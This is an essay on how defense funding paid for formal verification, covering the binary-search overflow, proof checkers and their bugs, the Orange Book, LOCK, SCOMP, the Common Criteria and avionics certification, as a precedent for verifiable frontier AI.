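# Defense funding of formal verification as a precedent for verifiable frontier AI

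## What formal verification is and how a state can pay for it

Formal verification means proving that a computer system meets its specification in every case the stated assumptions allow. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. A machine usually checks the proof, which covers even inputs that nobody thought to test. Formal methods is the broader term for mathematical techniques for writing specifications and checking software or hardware against them.

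MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, call the US military the world's most important single customer for computer systems from the 1940s onward. They date its worry about computer security to the 1960s, when people with different clearances began to share one machine. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, later put verified software on a helicopter in a program called HACMS. DARPA's *HACMS* presents the program as proof that military software can withstand cyberattack, and DARPA (2025) claims that "nothing works better than formal methods when it comes to cyber-hardening."

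Defense money has made some software provably reliable. Whether it could do the same for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, depends on what a proof establishes and how a state can pay people to produce one.

### One line of arithmetic

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating. The textbook program finds the middle position between low and high by computing (low + high) / 2 and rounding down. Jon Bentley proved a version of this program correct, and tested it, in his book *Programming Pearls*. Joshua Bloch wrote another version for Java's standard library. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch 2006) recounts that both versions contained the same error, which was in the book for two decades and in Java for about nine years before it broke somebody's program.

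The sum of low and high can be too large for the program to store. A signed 32-bit integer, the usual whole-number type in these programs, can hold values only up to 2,147,483,647. If low is 2,000,000,000 and high is 2,100,000,000, each fits, but their sum, 4,100,000,000, does not. In Java the sum wraps round to −194,967,296, half of that is −97,483,648, and the program fails when it looks for an entry at that negative position. Ordinary tests miss the fault because it needs a list of roughly a billion entries, which was inconceivable when Bentley wrote. Testing every case is impractical because there are about 2.3 quintillion valid pairs of low and high, and a machine checking a billion a second would need more than seventy years.

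A specification for the midpoint takes two clauses. Whenever 0 ≤ low ≤ high, no step of the calculation may leave the 32-bit range, and the result must be the true average rounded down. A verification tool turns such a demand into proof obligations, formulas that must all hold if the program is to meet its specification. AdaCore's *Proof of Program Integrity* describes one such tool, GNATprove, which generates a formula for each check that the program would otherwise have to make while running. For the addition in the midpoint, the obligation is:

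0 ≤ low ≤ high ≤ 2,147,483,647 implies low + high ≤ 2,147,483,647

The two numbers above disprove it. Levent Erkok's prover SBV finds a counterexample automatically. When low and high are both 2,147,483,647, the faulty line gives a midpoint of −1. With 64-bit integers, the same expression still overflows, but only at larger values, and the verifier in Gobra's *Overflow Checking* flags it in that case too.

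The repair is to compute low + (high − low)/2. Its proof goes step by step:

1. Since 0 ≤ low ≤ high, the difference high − low lies between 0 and high, so it fits.
2. Half the difference, rounded down, lies between 0 and high − low, so it fits too.
3. Adding low gives a number between low and low + (high − low), which is high. That also fits.
4. The value is right, because low + (high − low)/2 equals (low + high)/2 in ordinary arithmetic, and adding the whole number low does not disturb the rounding.

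The four lines cover all 2.3 quintillion cases. For the troublesome pair, the difference is 100,000,000, half of that is 50,000,000, and the midpoint is 2,050,000,000.

A person can check a four-line proof, but real proofs run to thousands of lines, so engineers use a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. The checker can be much smaller than the tools that search for proofs, so it deserves more trust. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, written for users of a verified operating-system core, notes that people are good at creating proofs and computers are very good at checking them. With a checker, it matters little who or what wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs an unusually suitable job for AI language models, since the checker will reject any invalid proof they produce.

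Proof checkers can have faults too, though, and several were found in 2026 in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. In July, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a bug that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have that bug, but another Lean release note records a bogus proof that nanoda also accepted. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a "proof" that exploited a mismatch between the logical definition of a text-slicing function and its compiled version. Its list of axioms contained an extra one, which amounted to trusting the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within days. These faults don't make machine-checked proof a bad investment, but a contractor whose payment depends on delivering a proof has a motive to exploit them that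 a mathematician lacks. A sensible buyer would rerun the proof on more than one checker and read the list of axioms.

### What a proof leaves out

Suppose the specification had required only a midpoint between low and high. The formula mid = low satisfies that, so a checker would rightly accept the proof. The search would still find its answers, but it would go through the list one entry at a time, so a list of a billion entries could take a billion steps instead of about thirty. No checker can detect that this specification is too weak, because the checker has only the specification to compare the program with.

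A proof can also mislead when it rests on a false assumption. The repaired formula assumes that low is at least 0. If low is −2,000,000,000 and high is 2,000,000,000, the subtraction overflows. Bentley made this kind of error when he wrote that his line set the midpoint to the average of the two ends, which is true of mathematical integers but not of the integers in a computer. Even the first repair that Bloch published for C and C++ relied on behavior that the C standard does not guarantee, as a reader pointed out two years later. Bloch concluded that a proof is not enough and "you have to test it too."

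The proofs about the seL4 core assume that the hardware works and that nobody has tampered with it. They don't cover timing channels, through which a program can leak secrets by how long it takes to act. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a given security property to hold. A proof can shrink that base but cannot eliminate it.

A recent trial shows where bugs tend to remain in verified software. AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a common compression library, in Lean and proved it correct. The central theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes testing the code with 105 million runs on deliberately malformed inputs. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did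 find a way to crash the part that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything, and a memory error in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program relies on. The runtime error was a familiar kind of bug. The code added 24 to a number near the 64-bit limit, the sum wrapped round to a small number, and the program set aside about 23 bytes for a vastly larger amount of data.

DARPA's claim that a proof of correct behavior "implies someone cannot hack it" holds for attacks that the specification rules out, on a machine that behaves as the model assumes. Such a proof still offers much more assurance than testing, and the zlib result supports the claim for the code that the proofs covered. For a component whose behavior comes from training on data, such as a neural network, writing the specification at all is often the harder job.

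### Three ways for a state to pay

Research funding pays for developing a technique, whether or not anyone later buys it. In the 1970s, government grants supported verification work at SRI International, a research institute in California. Under HACMS, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, one team of companies and universities shared an $18 million project over four and a half years. Such funding suits work too uncertain for any buyer to order. Its weakness is that a researcher can fully succeed by producing only a demonstration.

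Purchase demand is a buyer's willingness to pay for a property in the products it buys, or to insist on it. The supplier earns nothing extra for an interesting failure, but the buyer has to specify what it wants. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe the case of Autodin II, a secure data network for the Department of Defense. In 1976 a team led by Western Union won the contract with a design based on formal verification. The request for proposals had not adequately defined the requirements for formal specification and verification, and the parties went to court over what "formal specification" meant. The network gained its security certification two and a half years late, and in 1982 the department canceled it in favor of a more conventional design that relied on encryption.

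A certification requirement is a rule that a product may not be used until an authority accepts evidence about it. Aircraft software is the standard example. The state may spend little beyond the examiners' salaries. The manufacturer pays for the evidence and raises its prices to cover the cost, which airlines and eventually their passengers bear. The rule also protects a careful manufacturer from being undercut, since its rivals must produce evidence too. But it can entrench an expensive procedure, and manufacturers will aim for whatever the authority accepts, which may not be a proof.

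All three count as safety-directed demand when they reward reliability and verifiability rather than capability alone. They can overlap, as in Autodin II, where the department was the buyer and also required certification.

### Do private buyers pay too little?

A government has little reason to help pay for reliable software unless customers pay less than it is worth. The usual argument that customers underpay is about assurance, which means justified confidence that a system has a stated property, together with the evidence for it.

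Buyers have trouble judging how secure software is. Ross Anderson's 2001 essay *Why Information Security is Hard* compares the software market to economist George Akerlof's model of a used-car market. Half the cars are good and worth $3,000, half are bad and worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, and once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000 and only bad cars are on offer. Secure and insecure software can also look the same from outside, so a firm that spent heavily on security may be unable to charge for it. A machine-checked proof should help, because customers can rerun the checker, but they also need to understand the specification and the assumptions, which few can do.

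Others bear part of the harm, too. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might spend $100 to protect their own computer from viruses but hardly $1 to stop it from being used in an attack on Amazon or Microsoft. Liability can change behavior. US banks had to refund disputed cash-machine withdrawals unless they could prove the customer was mistaken or lying, and they suffered much less fraud than banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, where the customer bore the burden of proof. The US banks even spent less on security, but they used the money more effectively.

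The opposing view is that buyers and sellers know what they are doing. Anderson himself calls it "perfectly rational" in many software markets to ship early and fix the product later, because the first firm to gather users tends to keep them. Strict security can even make a product less valuable by making it harder for developers to write applications. This explains why sellers behave as they do, but it doesn't show that everyone else is better off. Kleppmann makes a stronger objection. He argues that for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them, and that verification would be very expensive even if developers bore the whole cost of their bugs. He gives the example of seL4, whose 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years to prove, or about half a working day per line. On those figures, customers who prefer more features are not spending too little on verification.

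Both sides can be right about different software. At seL4's prices, a proof of a photo-sharing app would have been a waste of money. But for code that guards secrets or keeps an aircraft in the air, the harm to outsiders is large enough for the argument about underpayment to apply. There is also some private demand for proofs. Lean (2026) points to Amazon's cloud business, which uses a privacy component backed by more than 12,000 lines of proof. DARPA sees a wider commercial case. Its *Formal Methods Examples* acknowledges a steep learning curve and a high upfront cost, but says that shorter development and better software will make up for them. Yet DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* says that broad adoption is still needed. Either the savings are smaller than DARPA believes, or customers and managers cannot see them.

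Proofs are also getting cheaper. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) reports that several language models proved four properties of a table-building routine in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. The routine was small, and the post acknowledges that the effort may scale badly in larger systems. If the trend holds, expense will be a weaker objection to formal verification, but there will also be less reason to subsidize writing proofs. Deciding what to prove and having someone independent check it would still cost money.

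A defense ministry has more reason than most customers in this market to pay for assurance, because it suffers many of the failures itself, and it is big enough to demand evidence. It can still misjudge quality. Anderson notes that managers often buy inferior products from big-name suppliers because doing so is unlikely to get them fired, and there is no obvious reason why procurement officers would behave differently.

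### Five questions for each case

Defense funders have had all these motives and used all these methods of payment, and a program can look like a success by one measure and a failure by another. Asking the same five questions about each case makes them comparable.

1. **Who paid?** Taxpayers may have funded the research, a ministry may have paid a higher price for the product, or a manufacturer may have charged its customers for certification.
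2. **What exactly was demanded?** A contract can ask for a proof of a named property, for a documented process, or for "security". Autodin II went to court over the difference.
3. **Who checked?** Under the Orange Book, the Pentagon's criteria for secure computers, the government evaluated products that it would itself rely on. Under the later European and international schemes the vendor pays the evaluator, which, Anderson argues, led vendors to shop around for the one who would give them the easiest ride.
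4. **Who else bought?** Most of the cost of a proof comes before the first sale, and further copies cost almost nothing. With many customers each pays a little, while a lone ministry pays for everything.
5. **What happened when the money stopped?** A proof applies to one version of a program. When the code changes someone has to repair the proof, and if nobody pays for that, users must choose between an aging verified version and a newer one without a proof.

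## The Orange Book and the market for verified operating systems

The Pentagon's first long campaign for provable security concerned time-sharing computers, which many people used at once from separate terminals. In 1970 the Air Force's Military Airlift Command wanted to handle occasional classified missions on the same mainframe that users without security clearances used for ordinary cargo and passenger traffic. This required a multilevel secure system, meaning one that can hold information at several classification levels and serve people with different clearances without leaking, and no vendor sold one.

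For about ten years the Department of Defense paid contractors to develop such systems. It then published a set of grades and invited computer makers to submit their commercial products. The grades appeared in August 1983 as the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover. The definitive version followed in 1985. The top grade, A1, required a mathematical proof about a product's design. Of the 76 evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998, four were at A1.

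### From building systems to grading them

The early money went to prototypes. DARPA, then called ARPA, paid the System Development Corporation for ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that gave each new file the classification of the most secret material its author had opened in that session. Only people entitled to see all of that material could open the new file. Schaefer, who wrote the mathematical description of these rules and later contributed to the Orange Book, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the rules confused and frustrated users at the Pentagon, who would close a file and find that they could not open it again. An Air Force review in 1969 judged the system's risks and limitations too great, and the projects that had planned to use it wound down.

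In 1972 a panel under the consultant James P. Anderson told the Air Force that the lack of multilevel secure computers was costing it $100 million a year, and proposed an $8 million research program. The panel based its plan on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to access data, resists tampering, and is small enough for people to analyze completely. The software part of this mechanism, the security kernel, would sit beneath the rest of the operating system so that faults elsewhere could not breach security.

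The panel assumed the usual order of defense work, in which research comes first, the government then issues a request for proposals, and capable suppliers respond. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner, who took part in the panel's work, finds it surprising that its report did not mention a commercial computer industry that treated the government as one customer among many.

Guardian, the most ambitious project of the period, aimed to rebuild Honeywell's Multics operating system around a kernel. Some senior Air Force executives thought that industry would solve any problem worth solving, headquarters never fully supported the funding, and the project collapsed in 1976. ARPA continued to fund at least four other secure systems. Their developers were all government research contractors, including Honeywell's contracting arm, and did not have to compete for customers in the commercial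 computer market.

Steve Walker, who had run ARPA's research on computer security, moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978 and pushed for a different strategy, in which manufacturers would build security into their normal products, sell them to anyone, and have a government agency evaluate them. The manufacturers disliked this less than building to a government specification. Walker hoped to put the evaluators in a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards. He told MacKenzie and Pottinger that when he informed Admiral Bobby Inman, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), Inman pounded his desk and said, "I will never let that happen." The evaluation center opened inside the NSA in 1981. The government paid for the evaluators and some research, while manufacturers paid for development and paperwork and hoped to recover the money from sales.

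### What each class required

The Orange Book had seven classes. Class D was for products with minimal or no protection. The table lists the other six, with Lipner's count of completed evaluations for each. The count includes some repeat evaluations of the same product and a few databases and network components.

| Class | Name | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Users can control who shares their files | 1 |
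| C2 | Controlled access protection | Adds audit records, and new files must not expose data from deleted ones | 32 |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | Adds classification labels and rules that users cannot switch off | 28 |
| B2 | Structured protection | Adds a documented formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | Security domains | Adds a convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
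| A1 | Verified design | Adds a formal specification and a proof that it fits the model | 4 |

The rules that begin at B1 come from a mathematical model by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a research center that advised the Air Force. Write L(x) for the classification of a file or the clearance of a program, with unclassified at the bottom and top secret at the top. Leaving aside special compartments such as nuclear secrets, the model has two main rules:

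1. A program s may read a file f only if L(s) ≥ L(f).
2. If a program reads file f while it can write to file g, then L(g) ≥ L(f).

The first rule is the familiar one for paper documents. The second guards against the Trojan horse, a program that does its advertised job and secretly does something else. Suppose a top-secret user runs a text formatter that contains hidden code for copying the text into an unclassified file. The first rule allows the formatter to read the text, because the user may read it. The second rule blocks the copy without anyone having to inspect the formatter.

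Bell and LaPadula also showed that a proof about such a system could use induction. If the system starts in a state that obeys the rules, and every operation that begins in such a state also ends in one, the system can never break them. A kernel has a limited list of operations, so a verifier can check them one at a time instead of imagining every possible attack.

The proof still showed only that a system followed the rules, not that the rules were adequate. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described "System Z", which responds to any request by lowering every file and every program to the lowest classification. Everyone can then read everything, yet McLean claimed that the theorem still holds. Specialists dispute whether this refutes the model, but it does show that a verifier who checks only the model's conditions could pass a useless system, much as a checker would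 accept the binary search that tries one entry at a time.

Practical systems also needed exceptions. A program that manages printing has to read top-secret text and then write unclassified text to another printer's queue, which the second rule forbids. Designers therefore exempted certain "trusted subjects", and verifiers had to examine each exempted program. The model also leaves out some ways of passing information, known as covert channels. For example, when a top-secret program opens an unclassified file for reading, other programs temporarily cannot write to it. An unclassified program that keeps trying to write can detect when it is blocked, so the top-secret program can send it a secret one binary digit at a time. Engineers could slow such channels down, but they could not remove them all from a machine whose users shared its resources.

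A1 kept all of this and added a formal top-level specification, which describes in mathematical notation what each operation of the trusted computing base does. The developer had to use a verification tool endorsed by the evaluation center to prove that this specification obeys the security model, and had to analyze covert channels formally. The developer also had to show how the specification corresponds to the source code, but didn't have to prove that the code was correct.

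The 1982 drafts had gone further, with a class A2, "verified implementation", that required proof down to the source code and developers with security clearances. The published book reduced A2 to a speculative section on what might lie beyond A1. There was good reason to hold back. One of the few finished code proofs of the period had progressed at perhaps two to six lines per working day, and probably fewer than 200 people could do such work. At that pace, one specialist would have needed between 35 and 110 years to verify Digital Equipment Corporation's later kernel, which had almost 50,000 executable statements.

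Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had built one of the leading automatic provers, called it a "travesty of mathematical proof" to have one team write the code while another verified a separate specification. Peter Neumann of SRI International answered that a code proof is irrelevant if the specification is wrong, and that by the time anyone had verified all of a product, it would be three or four versions out of date. He wanted to use proofs to find bad designs early. Experience gave some support to both sides. On one early project at the System Development Corporation, the programmers finished first and departed from the design, and the verifiers derived their "specification" from the code. Neumann's argument depends on whether design proofs find faults that matter, and the LOCK project later produced figures on this. No kernel's code was fully proved until seL4.

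### Digital's VAX security kernel

Digital, a major computer maker, conceived a security kernel for its VAX machines in 1981 and aimed for an A1 rating. The kernel was a virtual machine monitor, a layer of software that lets several operating systems share a computer while keeping them apart. A feasibility study was favorable in 1982, and a research prototype was running by 1984. To keep a hostile insider from planting a backdoor, Digital kept the development machine off the company network and in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory.

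Full field testing at outside sites began in late 1989. The developers called the test highly successful and were confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating. Digital canceled the product in 1990, before the evaluators reached a final verdict. The formal top-level specification, which would have run to more than 12,000 lines, was still unfinished.

Lipner, the manager who canceled the kernel, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that there was "not a sufficient market" and that dropping it made better business sense than shipping it at a loss. By then, the VAX model Digital had designed the kernel for was slow and expensive compared with newer ones. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office, and potential customers complained. Workstations were also replacing time-sharing. Export rules for products rated B3 or A1 would probably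 have interfered with many sales, even to close NATO allies. Digital had plans to deal with these problems but was not convinced that sales would cover the cost.

Some of Lipner's colleagues thought there were enough potential users to go ahead. Lipner was responsible for the losses and knew the business case, but he also had an interest in defending his decision. They may have disagreed less than it seems, because customers can praise a field test without placing an order, and the kernel needed several more years of spending before it could compete.

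### What LOCK's proofs cost and what they found

The government paid for the development of LOCK, the Logical Coprocessing Kernel. The NSA's evaluation center started the project in 1987 to build a system that would meet or exceed A1, and gave the contract to Honeywell, which spun the team off two years later as Secure Computing Corporation. Development to 1992 cost about $23 million. Federal contract rules required the staff to record their hours against more than 300 separate tasks, and few verification projects have left such detailed accounts. Smith (2001) used these records in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* to calculate the cost of the mathematical work.

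Formal assurance took 37,581 of LOCK's 211,391 hours of software work, or 18 percent. It added 58 percent to the 64,448 hours of ordinary programming on the trusted computing base. Smith, who worked for the company, thinks the 58 percent figure may be somewhat high because it leaves out work that the trusted software shared with the rest of the system. But it also leaves out the A1 evaluation, which LOCK never completed.

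Much of this effort was wasted because of the tools. The team wrote almost 34,000 lines in the verification language Gypsy, and 61 percent of them were lemmas, intermediate results needed only to help the automatic prover. Proofs took so long to run that one mathematician kept three computers busy at once. There were also doubts about whether the prover was sound, and its output was too long to check by hand. The team had more success with proofs written like those in a mathematics journal, for other mathematicians to read, although a reader might miss an error that a machine would catch.

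Smith also recorded which activities uncovered the flaws in LOCK's multilevel security:

| Activity | Share of flaws found | Share of assurance effort |
|---|---|---|
| System specifications | 21% | 19% |
| Formal model and design specification | 25% | 27% |
| Proofs | 25% | 8% |
| Matching specifications to code | 18% | 12% |
| Integration and testing | 11% | 34% |

The three formal activities (the middle rows) account for 68 percent of the flaws and 47 percent of the effort. This is good evidence for Neumann's view that design proofs are worthwhile because they expose mistakes, but it has limits. The proofs' 8 percent share of the effort leaves out the specifications, which had to be written first. LOCK's testing was thin because the system began as a research project in which formal work had priority. The sample may also have been small, since the percentages are consistent with a total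 of only 28 flaws.

By the end of the LOCK contract, military offices had filled up with personal computers, and Smith describes the system as "a solution looking for a problem." Secure Computing found a use for it in electronic mail. For about another $9 million, it turned LOCK into the Standard Mail Guard, which passes messages between secret and unclassified networks. The first guard went into operation in 1994. During one 90-day period, the developers, testers and formal assurance team found about 205 flaws in the guard. The formal team found 39 of them, or 19 percent, while its effort was between a third and a half of what went into testing. Only 24 of the flaws concerned multilevel security. Most of the rest were ordinary defects that a security proof has no reason to catch, but that could still make the guard unusable by crashing it. LOCK itself had been too unreliable for serious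 use, and it took a large testing program to make the guard run for weeks under load.

A more basic problem was that the proofs the Orange Book required were not what the guard's customer needed. The guard is meant to let approved messages go from a secret network to an unclassified one, which the multilevel rules forbid, so its mail software had to bypass those rules. The proofs for the first release showed that the guard enforced multilevel security except where privileged software bypassed it, and the mail software was one of those exceptions. Smith concedes that this made the formal analysis irrelevant until later releases extended the policy to cover how a guard should behave.

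Secure Computing never finished an A1 evaluation. It was a new and struggling company, and the evaluators might have demanded expensive changes to documents that other government reviewers had already seen. Instead, it gave the documents directly to its customers. Military sites approved the guard based on those documents and extensive third-party testing, so the buyers evidently valued the evidence but did not need the certificate.

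### Why so few customers came

Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP) is the best test of the competing explanations because it was certified early, receiving the first A1 rating in 1985. It then sold fewer than 30 units and never broke even. Slow evaluation can't explain those sales, since the product had already passed. When Honeywell considered moving SCOMP to newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would open up at most 5 percent more of the market than a B3 rating, so the company gave up further formal work and aimed for B3. Export controls can't explain the gap between A1 and B3 either, since the rules that worried Digital covered both classes.

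Even so, evaluation discouraged manufacturers. The first public draft of the Orange Book, in May 1982, described example systems for each class, some real and others still in development or only proposed. Later drafts and the final text left the examples out, and evaluators interpreted the wording without them. IBM's RACF, a security product that the first draft had listed as a candidate for C2, was rated C1. Evaluators insisted on extensive design documents even for C2 and B1, where the book required little, and manufacturers hired people to write papers that their own programmers never used. A 1988 entry in the center's online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security." Delays were worse at the top of the scale. Blacker, a set of devices for securing the Defense Data Network, received its A1 rating in 1991 after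 five years of evaluation. Manufacturers put up with the lesser burden at C2 because most of them had a standard operating system to sell and many customers to share the cost. A1 products had few customers, so delay and expense hurt them much more.

Those delays were partly responsible for the missing features. A company that needed eight years to build a kernel had to fix its design early, and both Digital's kernel and LOCK initially lacked networking, in a decade when offices were connecting their computers. Speed was less of a problem. The government had asked for LOCK to reach 80 percent of the performance of a comparable Unix system, and it reached about 97 percent on a commercial benchmark.

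Cheaper computers hurt the market for verified systems more, because they let the Pentagon manage without multilevel systems. Mainframes were so expensive that separate machines for secret and unclassified work looked wasteful, and the 1972 panel had based its estimate of $100 million a year on that kind of waste. Once offices could buy personal computers and servers by the hundred, they set up a separate network for each security level. People carried disks and tapes between the networks, a practice they called "sneakernet". Smith considers it cumbersome and risky, but it worked with ordinary equipment that was already on sale.

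Agencies could also buy something less secure. A developer told MacKenzie and Pottinger that requests for proposals would imply strong security requirements, which officials then waived or weakened. They describe a vicious circle. Secure systems took so long to build and evaluate that they were expensive and out of date when they reached the market, so officials chose cheaper, newer alternatives. Manufacturers then had fewer sales over which to spread their costs, and raised prices further. The Pentagon's guidance didn't recommend B1 products for multilevel work, yet the vast majority of companies selling multilevel systems sought only a B1 rating, which suggests that their customers didn't insist on more.

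The government did enforce the standard once, at the low end of its scale. In 1987 a federal committee told agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems, and the evaluation center adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". Evaluators completed 20 evaluations in the seven years to 1990 and 56 in the next eight, with a peak of 17 in 1994, mostly at C2 and B1. Some of these were repeats, and Lipner says the policy worked "by default", because an agency could hardly find a commercial operating system that had not been through a C2 evaluation. Still, many manufacturers sought evaluation when they could expect a rating to matter.

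An order to buy A1 systems might not have worked as well. Manufacturers could add the features C2 required to their standard products and sell them to everyone, but A1 required a separate product with few civilian buyers. Agencies might have requested so many waivers that the order had no effect. Such an order works only if there are products to choose from and officials prepared to refuse waivers. In the 1980s the Pentagon had few A1 products available and nobody responsible for refusing waivers.

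Lipner thinks enforcement was not the only problem. He argues that the government was too small a market to change how manufacturers built their products, and that neither commercial nor government customers valued the mandatory controls the Orange Book required. The Naval Research Laboratory tried a message system based on the Bell–LaPadula model and found it almost unusable, which supports his view. Banks, the most likely civilian buyers, cared more about preventing unauthorized changes to data than about keeping it secret, and they had no hierarchy of clearances. Bell himself accepted that the model's simple rules had to be "refined to accommodate reality better", which led to trusted subjects.

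Schaefer is kinder to the book, describing it as a distillation of what many researchers thought were the soundest proven practices. He says many of its authors expected its principles to apply to databases and networks too. Blacker only partly bears out that expectation. It earned its A1 rating, but its developers often had to go back to first principles, because on a network it's not always clear what counts as a program and what counts as a file. They also gave up on including the encryption functions in the proof, as beyond the state of the art.

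MacKenzie and Pottinger put more weight on the vicious circle and on the breakup of an early consensus about what security meant. Their explanation is fairly compatible with Lipner's, because officials are most likely to waive a requirement when the product that meets it is worse at their daily work, and A1 products usually were. If the Pentagon had enforced A1, vendors would have sold more kernels, but only because offices would have had to use systems built around rules that did not suit electronic mail or networks. The Standard Mail Guard found customers only after its makers had changed the job it did and, later, the policy they verified.

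### The Common Criteria and what was left

The American evaluation center accepted only American products. European countries set up their own scheme, and manufacturers who wanted to sell in both markets had to pay for two evaluations. Talks in the early 1990s led to an international standard, the Common Criteria, which replaced both schemes at the end of the decade. By 2015, according to Lipner, 17 countries carried out evaluations under it and another nine accepted the results.

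The Common Criteria corrected what Europeans regarded as a flaw in the Orange Book, whose classes combined two different scales. A product could move up only by adding both security functions and better evidence, so no class suited a simple device with very strong evidence behind it, although simple devices are the easiest to verify. SCOMP's kernel alone had about 10,000 lines of code, and the trusted software outside it had about as many. The Common Criteria separate what a product does from how thoroughly someone has checked it. Assurance runs from level EAL1, which requires functional testing, to EAL7, which, like A1, requires formal verification only of the design. The new system was harder for buyers to use. A program manager had been able to use the label "B2" without knowing what went into it, and one of the people behind the Orange Book warned that buyers who could now pick and choose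 would "get hurt real bad."

Better categories didn't make products more secure. From the late 1990s, independent researchers began to publish security flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. In 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems, the original purpose of the Orange Book, improved security too little to justify their cost. It would test narrowly defined features instead. The vast majority of the evaluated products had no formal proofs, so the evaluations' failure is weak evidence about verification and stronger evidence about certificates that rest on documents and a list of features.

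Lipner concludes that the Orange Book appears to have done more harm than good. He credits it with making manufacturers aware of security and with starting government evaluation of commercial products. The access controls and audit records required at C2 are now common, though he leaves open whether they would have spread anyway. He counts as harm the years of research on mandatory controls that few customers wanted. In 2014 he could find only one of the high-security products still on sale, a descendant of SCOMP.

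Pentagon money supported provers and verification languages through the 1970s and early 1980s. The evaluation center then made developers of its endorsed tools move them to Multics, when others were moving away from shared computers, and endorsement brought the tools under export controls. Walker told the NSA's managers not to let their staff get hold of such technologies "because they'll kill them." Some of the work survived in other products, such as Sidewinder, a commercial firewall in which Secure Computing reused LOCK's method of confining programs. Several of Smith's colleagues moved on to verifying integrated circuits, where he thought formal methods had found a practical use. MacKenzie and Pottinger, writing in 1997, expected the lead in verification to pass to systems on which lives depend, and expected Europe to play a far larger part there than it had in security.

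## Certification of avionics software in Britain and the United States

Airliners and military aircraft already depended on software whose failure could kill people. By convention, a failure that would destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion hours of flight (10⁻⁹ per hour). Engineers can argue for such a figure for hardware by multiplying the failure rates of independent parts. If three hydraulic pumps each fail independently once in a thousand hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This argument doesn't work for three copies of one program, because they contain the same mistakes and fail together, so the manufacturer needs another reason to trust the software.

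### How long a test would have to run

The obvious approach is to run the software for a long time and see whether it fails. Suppose it fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and testers run it for T hours under realistic conditions. The chance that they see no failure is e^(−λT). To claim with confidence 1 − α that the true rate is below λ, they need a test so long that software failing at rate λ would have had at most a chance α of getting through it:

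e^(−λT) ≤ α, so T ≥ −ln(α)/λ

For a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and 95 percent confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so the test must run for 3 × 10⁹ hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. A thousand copies running in parallel would need about 340 years, and if one failed, the engineers would have to fix the fault and restart the test.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center looked for ways around the problem. One was to extrapolate: each repair makes a program fail less often, so the trend might show when it will be reliable enough. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on a given input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. But even if such trends continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had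 to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years in the six programs they examined. Another way was to test faster than real time, but this helps only with systems that take in data slowly, and a flight control system reads its inputs ten or more times a second.

Another idea is to have separate teams write versions of the program that vote on the output, in the hope that the versions will fail independently. Butler and Finelli answer that confirming independence at such low failure rates would require the same impossible tests. They also thought that experiments with multiple versions were evidence against independence.

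These calculations treat the program as a black box. An engineer who has read the code, or proved something about it, has further reasons for confidence, but there is no accepted way to convert them into a failure rate. DO-178C, the current civil guidance on aircraft software, provides none. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its explanation that existing prediction methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed." A certification authority therefore has to judge how developers built and checked the software. It can prescribe the method, or specify the evidence it requires and let the manufacturer choose how to produce it.

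### Britain prescribes formal methods

Britain's Ministry of Defence initially chose to require formal methods for safety-critical software. In April 1989, a member of Parliament asked whether the ministry's planned standard for such software would make them compulsory, and the minister replied that consultation would settle the matter (Hansard, 1989). The interim version of the standard, Defence Standard 00-55, came out in April 1991 and, according to *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55* (Bradley, 1993), "mandates the use of formal methods." A companion standard, 00-56, set out how suppliers should analyze hazards and sort systems into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 was the most critical.

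Suppliers had to write a formal specification and design, and give formal arguments linking the specification to the design and the design to the code. The Orange Book's A1 class had required proof only about the design. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) reports that suppliers complained this level of formality was unrealistic with the technology of the day. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* describes the standards as a forum for the fears and aspirations of Britain's safety-critical software engineers.

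The suppliers' argument had merit, because some aircraft then entering service had begun development in the late 1970s, when few tools for formal work existed. The ministry was also buying more off-the-shelf equipment, for which civil regulators did not require formal methods. King and colleagues believed that their project was the first completed under the 1991 rules, but the ministry had already replaced those rules by the time they published.

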